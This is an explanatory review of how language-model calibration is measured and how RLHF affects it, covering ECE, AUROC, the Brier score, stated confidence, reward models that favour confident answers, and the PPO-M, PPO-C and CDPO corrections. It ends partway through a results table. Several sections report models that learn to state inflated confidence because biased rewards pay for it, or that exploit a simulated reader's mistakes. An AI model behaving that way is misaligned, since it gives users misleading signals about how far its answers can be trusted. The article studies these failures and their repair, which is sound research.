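# Measuring and repairing calibration in language models after RLHF

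## What calibration is and how confidence is measured after RLHF

Calibration is how closely the confidence given for a set of answers matches the share of those answers that are right. A language model that gives 1,000 answers at 70% confidence is calibrated at that level if about 700 of them are correct. If only 500 are correct, the model is overconfident, and if 900 are correct, it is underconfident. One of the standard measures, the Brier score, comes from a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier in the *Monthly Weather Review* on checking probability forecasts.

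Calibration is a separate property from accuracy. Two models may both be right 90% of the time, but if one reports low confidence in most of its errors, its users know which answers to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, use this comparison to argue that benchmarks should report calibration alongside accuracy. They also point out that a model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong.

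Calibration became a more urgent subject for chat models after OpenAI published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report stated that GPT-4 was highly calibrated after its first stage of training but much less so after later training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### The stages of training

Developers first pre-train a chat model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and each training step raises the probability of the token that came next. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model to imitate example answers. The result is called the SFT model.

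RLHF usually starts from the SFT model. People look at pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and the larger the difference between two scores, the more likely it is that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Finally the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often PPO (proximal policy optimization), shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from the SFT model. Written out, training looks for the model π that maximizes

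$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\right),$$

where KL is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shortcut that trains the language model on the preferred and rejected answers themselves, without a separate reward model.

Pre-training and RLHF put different pressures on the model's probabilities. If half of all texts continue a phrase one way and half another way, a model does best in pre-training by giving each continuation 50%. Under RLHF, if one of two answers scores even slightly higher, the reward term alone favours giving that answer all of the probability, and only the penalty pulls the other way. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, give this as a reason to expect poor calibration after RLHF.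 (Reward models also tend to score confident-sounding answers higher, which is a further problem.)

### Measuring confidence

Researchers commonly measure a language model's confidence in two ways. Answer probability is the probability that the model gives a particular answer. Researchers calculate it from the model's output probabilities or, if the developer hides those, estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer appears. Stated confidence, often called verbalized confidence, is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, either a number such as 80% or a phrase such as "very likely". The two measures can differ, and a finding about one may not hold for the other. Both are easiest to use when an answer is short and either right or wrong, because a long text contains many claims and a single number can't describe the model's confidence in all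 of them.

The most widely used measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\mathrm{conf}_b-\mathrm{acc}_b\,\right|.$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. For 60 of them its confidence is 90%, and 45 (75%) are right. For the other 40 its confidence is 60%, and 24 (60%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. Because the formula uses absolute gaps, ECE would also be 0.09 if the model were underconfident by the same amount. The result also depends on where the researcher draws the boundaries between groups, and papers rarely justify that choice.

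A larger weakness of ECE is that it can be zero even when confidence is useless for finding errors. If the model in the example had given every answer 69% confidence, its ECE would have been zero because it got 69 answers right, but its confidence would not have helped identify the 31 wrong ones. So researchers often also report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. The example has 69 × 31 = 2,139 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 720 of them and the two tie in 1,059, which gives an AUROC of 0.58. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all leaves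 it unchanged.

A proper scoring rule takes account of both things at once. It is a score for probability forecasts whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one; lower is better. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the expected score for reporting *p* works out to

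$$(p-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

which is smallest at *p* = *q*. The logarithmic score charges −log *p* for a right answer and −log(1 − *p*) for a wrong one. It is also proper, but it punishes confident errors far harder: a wrong answer at 100% costs 1 under the Brier score and infinitely much under the log score. Pre-training uses the log score on each next token, which is one reason to expect a pre-trained model to be calibrated. Not every sensible-looking score is proper. If the penalty were the plain distance between *p* and *y*, a forecaster with a 70% chance of being right would do best by reporting 100%.

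In the worked example the Brier score is 0.222. Assigning 69% confidence to every answer would give a slightly better score of 0.214, because the model's overconfidence in the 90% group raised its score by more than its weak ability to rank answers lowered it. If the model had given that group the correct 75%, the score would have been 0.2085.

Temperature scaling can make repairs of that kind after training, using a single number fitted on held-out questions with known answers. Tian and colleagues' version raises each probability to a power β and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.5, a confidence of 90% in a right-or-wrong question becomes 75%, which matches the accuracy of the overconfident group in the example. But the same β lowers the 60% group's confidence to 55%, although that group was already well calibrated, so ECE falls from 0.09 to 0.02 rather than to zero. AUROC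 stays at 0.58 because the order of the answers by confidence does not change.

### GPT-4 before and after

OpenAI measured calibration using answer probabilities on part of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It recorded the probability that the model gave to each of the choices A to D, grouped these probabilities by size, and compared the probabilities in each group with the share of choices that were correct. The pre-trained model had an ECE of 0.007, which rose to 0.074 after post-training. The two versions did about equally well on average across the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried.

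Such before-and-after comparisons of the same model are rarer than one might expect, but this one covers only one model on part of one benchmark. It also measures the combined effect of everything OpenAI did after pre-training, and OpenAI withheld the details of its training method, so readers cannot separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of reinforcement learning. Tian and colleagues found that RLHF also generally worsened the calibration of answer probabilities in Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

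Developers have mostly not reported calibration results since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine later model families or releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none.

### Asking the model for several guesses

If RLHF distorts a model's answer probabilities, the model may still be able to state a better-calibrated probability when asked. Tian and colleagues tested this on five models that had been through RLHF: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and the chat version of Llama 2. They used 1,000 factual questions each from TriviaQA (trivia) and SciQ (science exams), and all 817 from TruthfulQA, which is designed to draw out common misconceptions. They estimated answer probability by sampling ten answers to each question and taking the share that agreed with the most common one. Ten samples give a coarse estimate,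 but doubling the number for ChatGPT made no meaningful difference. They compared this estimate with several kinds of stated confidence, including a prompt that asks for four guesses with a probability for each. For that prompt, they counted the guess with the highest stated probability as the answer.

For GPT-4 the ECE came out as follows.

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
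|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability, ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

On SciQ, having the model state its confidence as a number helped little by itself. Nearly all of the improvement came from asking for four guesses. The idea comes from a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives before answering. Fitting a temperature for each method narrowed the gap between answer probability and four guesses but did not close it. The SciQ figures were then 0.165 for answer probability and 0.059 for four guesses.

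Better calibration did not always come with better discrimination. The paper's AUC, which is different from AUROC, tracks the model's accuracy on the remaining questions as it skips those with low confidence. On SciQ, AUC was 0.820 for answer probability and 0.815 for four guesses, so the benefit there came from the size of the confidences rather than their order. On TruthfulQA, discrimination did improve, with AUC rising from 0.462 to 0.619.

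Asking for confidence worked well for the GPT models and Claude 2, but less consistently for the others. For Claude 1, asking for a single guess gave a higher ECE than using answer probability on both SciQ (0.265 against 0.216) and TruthfulQA (0.440 against 0.432). Asking for four guesses helped on both datasets, but less than it did for GPT-4. For Llama 2, asking for four guesses lowered ECE on all three datasets, but worsened the selective-accuracy measure on TriviaQA and SciQ.

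Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average "(squared)" error. Squaring would change the scale, so the worked example above would score 0.0135 instead of 0.09. However, the published figures are most likely ordinary gaps or square roots of averaged squares. An average squared gap can never exceed the Brier score of the same confidences, but in one row for Claude 1 on TruthfulQA, the ECE is 0.358 and the Brier score is 0.340, both after temperature scaling. ECE values can be compared within the paper either way, but small differences between its values and those of other papers are weak evidence of a difference in calibration.

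### Asking several times

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, divide measuring a model's confidence into three choices: how to prompt the model, how to get several responses, and how to combine them. The prompt can ask plainly, ask for step-by-step reasoning first, ask for several guesses, or show the model its own answer in a fresh conversation and ask how likely it is to be right. A researcher can get several responses by, for instance, repeating the question, rewording it or adding a misleading hint. The responses can then be combined by counting how many agree, weighting that count by the stated confidences, or fitting a set of probabilities to the order in which the model ranks its guesses. The team tried combinations of these methods on GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and Llama 2, with eight datasets of common-sense, arithmetic, symbolic, legal and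 ethical questions.

Plain stated confidence did badly. Most of the numbers fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and the paper suggests the models may be imitating how people talk about confidence. GPT-4 was the best of the five models, with an average ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.627, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Newer systems seem to round less. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, used multiples of five only 61.1% of the time.

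ECE can be low even when a model's confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 with step-by-step prompting reached a seemingly excellent ECE of 0.064. It stated 100% confidence on every problem and solved 93.6% of them, so the ECE was equal to its error rate. Because every answer had the same confidence, the AUROC could only be 0.5, and the confidence gave no help in finding the mistakes.

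Repeating the question worked much better on this kind of problem. For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the stated confidence from a single step-by-step response had an AUROC of 0.548. Generating five responses and using the share that agreed as the confidence raised the AUROC to 0.927. On professional law, the same change raised it only from 0.522 to 0.656.

Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better than the frequency of an answer among samples, while Xiong and colleagues often found the reverse. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. When a model makes a calculation error, it tends to make a different one each time, so disagreement among samples is a sign of error. But on questions about popular misconceptions, like those in TruthfulQA, a model may repeat the same wrong answer in every sample, which gives that answer a high probability.

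The baselines also differ, because Xiong and colleagues mostly compared repeated sampling with a single guess and a stated confidence, which was also the weaker form in the earlier study. When they asked GPT-3.5 for several guesses in one response, ECE was lower than when confidence came from agreement among five samples. This held on law (0.167 against 0.260), business ethics (0.124 against 0.207) and StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of inference (0.140 against 0.233). Averaged over five datasets, sampling had the higher AUROC (0.730 against 0.652), and the two methods had nearly the same ECE. Asking for several guesses in one response might therefore suit someone who wants believable confidence figures, while repeated sampling is the better choice for catching errors in arithmetic.

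Xiong and colleagues do not show that RLHF caused the 80-to-100% cluster, because they compare no model before and after RLHF. Their results do show that stated overconfidence can appear without it. The worst average ECE, 0.52, belongs to GPT-3, the oldest of the five models. Next comes Vicuna at 0.461, which its makers had fine-tuned on example conversations without RLHF. Low accuracy explains part of these high scores. GPT-3's ECE on GSM8K was 0.827, which a model with high stated confidence can only reach by getting fewer than one problem in five right. Testing whether RLHF makes stated overconfidence worse requires matched models with and without RLHF. OpenAI's result for GPT-4 cannot settle the question either, because it concerns answer probability, not stated confidence.

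### Stated confidence in the models of 2026

All of these models are now several generations old. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested some of the newest ones in November 2026. Each model had to name the person who wrote a text, such as a story, a scientific paper, a Reddit comment or a peer review, and state its confidence. Claude Fable 5.2 was underconfident, naming the right person 27.0% of the time with an average stated confidence of 17.5%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was overconfident, with 16.7% of its answers right and an average confidence of 23.0%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was slightly overconfident, at 10.9% and 13.9%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most overconfident of the four, at 5% and 43%. Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more in 0.3% of its answers, compared with 3.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

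Underconfidence in a chat model would have been surprising in 2023, but it has now been found more than once. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four of its question types, though five of the 15 models tested had worse Brier scores than a guesser who states 25% confidence on every four-way question. But not every Claude model is underconfident on every task. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,000 questions with images from the MMMU-Pro benchmark, and all eight were overconfident. Claude Sonnet 5 had an ECE of 0.108, and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy among the eight was 59.6 percentage points.

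Models are still severely overconfident on very hard problems, at least when they forecast their success before the attempt. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that remained after an audit, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% on every problem. Because the model chose the problems and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, the experiment doesn't test its lower forecasts. The model did tend to give higher forecasts to the problems it settled, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70.

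## Why reward models favour stated confidence, and two corrections

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether RLHF makes stated confidence worse. They compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before and after PPO, and the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 before and after DPO. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The SFT models used a fairly wide range of ratings, but after PPO or DPO the models mostly gave ratings near the top. The pattern was similar on five other datasets.

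The team suspected that the reward model favoured high stated confidence. If an answer earns more reward for ending in "Confidence: 9" than in "Confidence: 2", regardless of its quality, training will teach the language model to write high numbers.

### Scoring the same answer twice

They tested this on RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") answer. They added an instruction to the prompt asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, then appended a random score to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. The table gives results for ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, and for the reward model the team later used to train Llama 3.

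| How often the reward model scored... | ArmoRM | Llama 3 reward model |
|---|---|---|
| the rejected answer above the chosen one, no confidence given | 8% | 17% |
| a chosen answer higher with high confidence than with low | 97% | 97% |
| a rejected answer higher with high confidence than with low | 87% | 94% |
| a high-confidence rejected answer above a low-confidence chosen one | 59% | 52% |

The third row is the most informative because it covers rejected answers, whereas high confidence in a good answer may be justified. But a rejected answer isn't always wrong. One in the test gives sensible advice on cleaning a car, so a reward model's preference for high confidence there isn't obviously a mistake.

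All 15 reward models Leng and colleagues tried, including some DPO models used as scorers, preferred high confidence. The instruction accounts for part of this preference. Without it, ArmoRM's preference for high confidence fell to 61% on chosen answers and 53% on rejected ones. The Llama 3 reward model's preference changed much less, to 92% and 87%.

Reward models are rarely trained on numerical confidence scores, so they have probably carried over a more general preference for assured answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found such a preference in five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art. They put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before some answers. All five models scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, and their accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer was hedged.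 These results make the bias look robust but don't establish its cause. The people who label the data may prefer confident answers, or good answers in the data may contain fewer hedges.

Fein and colleagues also repeated the appended-score test with the labels "low", "medium" and "high". They checked whether each reward model preferred a higher label on the questions where it ranked the correct answer first. The correlation ranged from 0.001 to 0.350, so the better reward models connect confidence with correctness, though weakly.

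### PPO-M: retraining the reward model

The first correction, PPO-M, fine-tunes an existing reward model before PPO begins. Each training example contains a chosen answer *y*<sub>c</sub> and a rejected answer *y*<sub>r</sub>, each paired once with a random high score *h* and once with a random low score *l*. The loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_c,h)-R(x,y_c,l)\big)+\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_r,l)-R(x,y_r,h)\big)\right],$$

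where *R* is the reward and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). The first term pushes the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen answers, and the second to prefer low confidence on rejected ones. The method needs no answer key, only the usual preference data. The team drew the pairs from a dozen public datasets and, where quality ratings were available, kept those with a clear difference in quality.

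After this training, the Llama 3 reward model scored high confidence above low confidence on 64% of chosen answers, and low above high on 62% of rejected ones. The training removed most of the blanket bias toward high confidence, but the model is still poor at identifying when confidence is deserved. When no confidence scores were attached, it distinguished chosen answers from rejected ones about as well as before.

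The loss also doesn't tie each confidence score to a probability. If answers of a certain kind are chosen with probability *q*, the loss is smallest when the reward for high confidence exceeds the reward for low confidence by log(*q*/(1 − *q*)), which is positive whenever *q* is above one half. A language model trained against this reward therefore gets a higher reward for stating high confidence whenever its answer is more likely good than bad. Because the high scores are random numbers from 7 to 10, the reward model doesn't learn from this loss to treat a 7 differently from a 10.

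Fein and colleagues tried a repair that needs no retraining. They found the directions in the reward model's internal activations that were associated with its choice of confidence label, and subtracted them. For one reward model, this raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.182 to 0.386. For another, the full correction lowered the correlation from 0.350 to 0.129, apparently because it removed useful information along with the bias.

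### PPO-C: adjusting the reward

PPO-C leaves the reward model as it is. When a prompt asks for confidence, the training program removes the stated score from the answer and has the reward model score the rest, which gives r̂. It then compares r̂ with Δr, a running average of recent rewards, and pays out

$$r=\hat r+w(\hat r-\Delta r)(s-0.5),$$

where *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and *w* sets the size of the adjustment. Take *w* = 2 and Δr = 0.8. An answer that scores 1.2 is above average, so it earns 1.52 with a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.96 with a confidence of 0.2. For a below-average answer that scores 0.4, the same two confidences earn 0.08 and 0.64.

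The direction is sensible, but the amounts don't reward honest probabilities. The reward is linear in *s*, so it is always highest at one end of the range. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of producing the answer worth 1.2 and a 30% chance of producing the one worth 0.4. Stating 70% earns 1.024 on average, but stating 100% earns 1.12.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that, to avoid this, the extra reward for being right has to become very small compared with the extra penalty for being wrong as stated confidence approaches 100%. Rewards built on the Brier score have this property. Under PPO-C, the two stay in fixed proportion, so when a model is likely to do better than average, its expected reward is highest at 100% confidence.

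PPO-C also rewards confidence in answers that score above average, even if they are wrong. If most answers in training are wrong, the less bad ones can still beat the average and earn more for high confidence. A related problem is that reward models learn only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that these comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. If a reward model happens to score all recipes highly, PPO-C will encourage high confidence in every recipe.

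### What the corrections achieved

Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with both methods, using 20,480 prompts. They asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Their ordinary PPO runs included no such requests, so they added a control, PPO†, which used the same prompts as PPO-M but kept the original reward model. The calibration and accuracy figures below are for CommonsenseQA with direct answers. MT-Bench and Arena-Hard measure general performance as a chat assistant.

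| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3, SFT | 0.208 | 0.589 | 0.718 | 7.34 | 10.0 |
| Llama3, PPO | 0.173 | 0.582 | 0.764 | 8.00 | 14.6 |
| Llama3, PPO† | 0.222 | 0.511 | 0.775 | 7.81 | 13.4 |
| Llama3, PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.557 | 0.771 | 8.05 | 14.1 |
| Llama3, PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.584 | 0.770 | 7.87 | 13.7 |
| Mistral, SFT | 0.163 | 0.560 | 0.774 | 7.65 | 9.2 |
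| Mistral, PPO | 0.177 | 0.559 | 0.775 | 7.84 | 10.5 |
| Mistral, PPO† | 0.185 | 0.567 | 0.776 | 7.83 | 11.7 |
| Mistral, PPO-M | 0.116 | 0.530 | 0.763 | 7.95 | 9.9 |
| Mistral, PPO-C | 0.131 | 0.543 | 0.759 | 7.92 | 11.4 |

The full results compare both corrections with ordinary PPO on two models and six datasets, using direct and step-by-step answers, for a total of 48 comparisons. ECE was lower in 47 of them, with little loss of accuracy or chat quality. AUROC was higher in only 29, although the paper describes it as consistently higher. On TruthfulQA with direct answers, PPO-C cut Llama3's ECE from 0.425 to 0.349, but AUROC fell to 0.486, slightly worse than chance. The corrections mostly brought overall confidence closer to accuracy, and did much less to make confidence higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

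PPO-C got good results even though its reward favours extreme confidence, probably because training was short and PPO's penalty kept the model close to where it started. The method can easily fail, as it did in a variant that held Δr at its starting value. That variant's ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.225, worse than after ordinary PPO. On GSM8K, its ECE equalled the error rate, a sign of full confidence in every answer. Rewards tend to rise during training, so nearly every answer probably ended up scoring above the fixed average.

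Raising *w*, which controls the size of the adjustment, from 0.5 to 2 lowered Llama3's ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.155 to 0.046, but its Arena-Hard score fell from 14.7 to 13.7. Using PPO-M and PPO-C together gave no benefit, with an ECE of 0.177. The team thinks this is because PPO-M trains the reward model on answers with confidence scores attached, and PPO-C then removes those scores before computing the reward.

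### The extension to DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but the language model being trained supplies an implicit reward for each answer. This reward, β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*)), measures how much more likely the answer has become than under a reference model. Leng and colleagues put it into the two terms of the PPO-M loss, added them to the ordinary DPO loss, and called the result CDPO. CDPO directly raises the probability of a high confidence score relative to a low one after a chosen answer, and does the reverse after a rejected answer.

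On CommonsenseQA with direct answers, CDPO lowered Mistral's ECE from 0.177 to 0.051 and raised AUROC from 0.574 to 0.617. More DPO training on the same answers without confidence scores lowered ECE to 0.116, so the new terms account for only about half of the reduction in ECE. For Llama3, the extra DPO training barely changed ECE (0.301 to 0.300), while CDPO lowered it to 0.170.

Compared with the original DPO models, CDPO raised AUROC in all 24 combinations of model, dataset and answer style, a much better record than PPO-M's or PPO-C's. It lowered ECE in all but one combination, Mistral on SciQ with direct answers, where ECE rose from 0.085 to 0.097. Chat quality held up on MT-Bench, but on Arena-Hard it rose for Mistral (13.4 to 15.9) and fell for Llama3 (15.9 to 14.7).

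### Does the biased reward cause the overconfidence?

The paper states that ordinary PPO worsens calibration compared with SFT, but its results for Llama3 mostly show the opposite. ECE fell in nine of the 12 combinations of dataset and answer style, and accuracy rose in all nine. Mistral's ECE rose in eight of the 12, but never by more than 0.02.

These figures are compatible with the shift towards high ratings. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, Llama3's average confidence on CommonsenseQA rose from about 92.6% after SFT to 93.7% after PPO. Most of the overconfidence was present before PPO. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed even though the model became more confident.

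Ordinary PPO is also a weak test of the reward-model explanation, because its prompts did not include requests for confidence scores that the reward model could favour. PPO†, which did include them, is a better test. Under PPO†, Llama3's average confidence on CommonsenseQA was 99.7%, and its AUROC fell almost to chance. On GSM8K with direct answers, the model was right 10.5% of the time and its ECE was 0.895, exactly its error rate. With the same prompts and the corrected reward model, PPO-M had a lower ECE than PPO† in all 24 comparisons across the two models. This is the paper's best evidence that a reward model's bias towards high confidence scores can pass to the language model.

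The effect was weaker in Mistral, where PPO† had a higher ECE than ordinary PPO in only six of 12 cases. The team trained Mistral with a fifth of Llama3's learning rate and five times the initial penalty for moving away from the SFT model, so Mistral had less opportunity to learn the bias.

Lamparth and colleagues found a case in which the bias did not pass to the trained model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on general chat prompts with GRPO, a relative of PPO, using one of the reward models that had penalised hedging in tests by Fein and colleagues. Stated confidence, AUROC and accuracy on TriviaQA all stayed at their starting levels. When they added a penalty for long answers, average confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.65, and accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.41. One plausible reason is that hedges make answers longer, so a model penalised for length drops them.

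The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, and may have picked up most of its overconfidence then, so the experiment can't rule out an effect of reward models at that earlier stage. But it does show that a biased reward model is not enough by itself to make a chat model more overconfident, and that a change with no obvious connection to confidence can.

### The effect of the chat format

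Another explanation concerns how a chat model reads its own words. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open-weight chat models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They showed each model a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In one version the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and in the other it appeared as part of the user's message.

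On MMLU, the models' stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer was presented as their own, and ECE was 0.179 higher. The test covered all four options for each question, so the "own" answer was often one that the model would not have picked. The wording also changed slightly, from "the answer" to "your answer", which may account for some of the difference. The effect ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama model to 35 for the larger Qwen3 model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed a difference of 11 points.

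This result suggests an easy repair that needs no training, which is to present the model's answer as if the user had written it and then ask the model for its confidence. The result is also the opposite of what we would expect from sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users.

The chat format adds less to the problem than instruction tuning does. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared answer probabilities in the pre-trained models, in the chat models without the formatting that marks conversational turns, and in the chat models with it. Instruction tuning raised ECE by an average of 13.1 percentage points, and the formatting added another 2.7. Stated percentages were also worse calibrated in all six chat models than in their pre-trained versions, which were already poorly calibrated, with ECEs from 0.17 to 0.52. As with OpenAI's figures for GPT-4, the comparison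 can't separate the effect of training on example answers from that of training on rewards.

The chat format doesn't explain the results of Leng and colleagues either, because their models always rated their own answers, whichever training they had received. If models tend to trust their own words, that might explain why the SFT models were so confident to begin with, but not why PPO† and PPO-M, which differed only in the reward model, had such different results.

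## Training long answers to convey calibrated confidence

The methods so far attach one confidence figure to one short answer. A one-paragraph biography might give a birthplace, three employers and a prize, and the model may know some of these well and be guessing at the rest. If two of the five claims are wrong, the paragraph is only partly right, so there is no single right-or-wrong outcome to compare a confidence figure with. Even if the model accurately said that 60% of the claims were true, the reader wouldn't know which ones to check.

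Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, got around this problem by measuring the calibration of the reader's forecasts.

### Judging a text by its reader's forecasts

Suppose a doctor asks a model for a note on a patient. Later the doctor has to decide which illness the patient has, and uses the note to give each possible diagnosis a probability. The model is calibrated for this reader if forecasts made in this way are calibrated. Band and colleagues define several versions of this condition, and their experiments measure the one that concerns only the reader's favoured answer:

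$$\Pr\left(\text{favoured answer is right}\;\middle|\;\max_y f(x,z)_y=p\right)=p,$$

where *z* is the text, *x* is the question and *f*(*x*, *z*)<sub>*y*</sub> is the probability the reader gives to answer *y*. The definition depends on the reader. If "probably" means 60% to one person and 80% to another, the same text can be calibrated for the first and not for the second.

The definition is also useful for making decisions. Suppose a wrong diagnosis carries a loss of 1, a right one carries no loss, and ordering another test carries a loss of 0.3. The doctor should then act on the favoured diagnosis only when its probability is above 70%. If the forecasts are calibrated, no other cut-off does better on average, and the doctor can calculate the expected loss in advance.

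### Two stages of training

The first stage teaches the model to put confidence statements into its text. Band and colleagues started from the pre-trained Llama 2 7B and turned 10,000 TriviaQA questions into requests of the form "Write a paragraph about...". The model wrote eight paragraphs for each request, and Claude 2 condensed them into one summary, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If six of the eight paragraphs credited a song to one band and the other two credited it to another, the summary would give about 75% confidence to the first band and 25% to the second. The team then fine-tuned Llama 2 on the summaries so that it could write such a paragraph in a single attempt.

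This stage estimates the probability of an answer by repeated sampling, then converts it into stated confidence. It doesn't use the correct answers, so if the model makes the same mistake in all eight paragraphs, the summary will present the mistake as certain.

The second stage does use the correct answers. The model writes a paragraph, a simulated reader answers the original question from that paragraph, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the true answer. This is a proper scoring rule, so conveying the true chances earns the most on average. Suppose that on questions of a certain kind the model's first candidate is right 60% of the time, its second 30% and its third 10%. Text that conveys these chances earns

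$$0.6\log 0.6+0.3\log 0.3+0.1\log 0.1=-0.90$$

on average. Text that conveys 98%, 1% and 1% earns −1.85. A reward for naming the right answer first would pay the same for both.

The simulated reader consists of two smaller networks, which the team trained to imitate Claude 2's forecasts. One lists the candidate answers in the paragraph, and the other gives each candidate a probability. Because the second network rates the candidates separately, their probabilities need not add up to 1. The log reward alone would therefore favour text that led the reader to give every candidate 100%. The full objective adds two penalties:

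$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log f(x,z)_y-\gamma\left|1-\sum_{y'}f(x,z)_{y'}\right|-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(z|q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(z|q)}\right],$$

where *q* is the request, γ is 5 and λ is 0.1. If the reader gave three candidates 100% each, the first term would be a perfect 0, but the second would subtract 10. Band and colleagues prove that with any γ above 1, the first two terms together are highest when the reader's probabilities are the true ones. The last term is the usual KL penalty, which here discourages the model from exploiting the simulated reader's mistakes. The team also set a minimum probability of 0.0001, so leaving out the true answer costs about 9.2 rather than infinitely much.

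For example, one test question asks what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns (the correct answer is the silencer). A version of Llama 2 trained only for factual accuracy wrote that he invented the Maxim machine gun. The calibrated version gave a 50% chance to the Maxim gun, 25% to the silencer and 25% to "the machine gun". It still favoured the wrong answer, but a reader would have known from these probabilities to check it.

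### Results on questions and biographies

The main baseline was this factuality-trained version, which the team trained with PPO on the same TriviaQA questions, using a reward for correct answers. Both models then wrote paragraphs for new TriviaQA questions and for three sets they had not trained on: Jeopardy, SciQ and BioASQ, a set of expert-written biomedical questions. Claude 2 acted as the reader.

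The models also wrote biographies of 500 people. Claude 2 split each biography into claims, dropped the subjective ones and checked the rest against Wikipedia. It converted phrases expressing confidence into probabilities using a list from a study of human readers, in which "likely" means 75%. Each cell in the table gives accuracy and then ECE.

| Test | Factuality RL | Summaries only | Summaries and RL | GPT-4 asked for probabilities |
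|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.633 / 0.367 | 0.610 / 0.166 | 0.647 / 0.108 | 0.777 / 0.212 |
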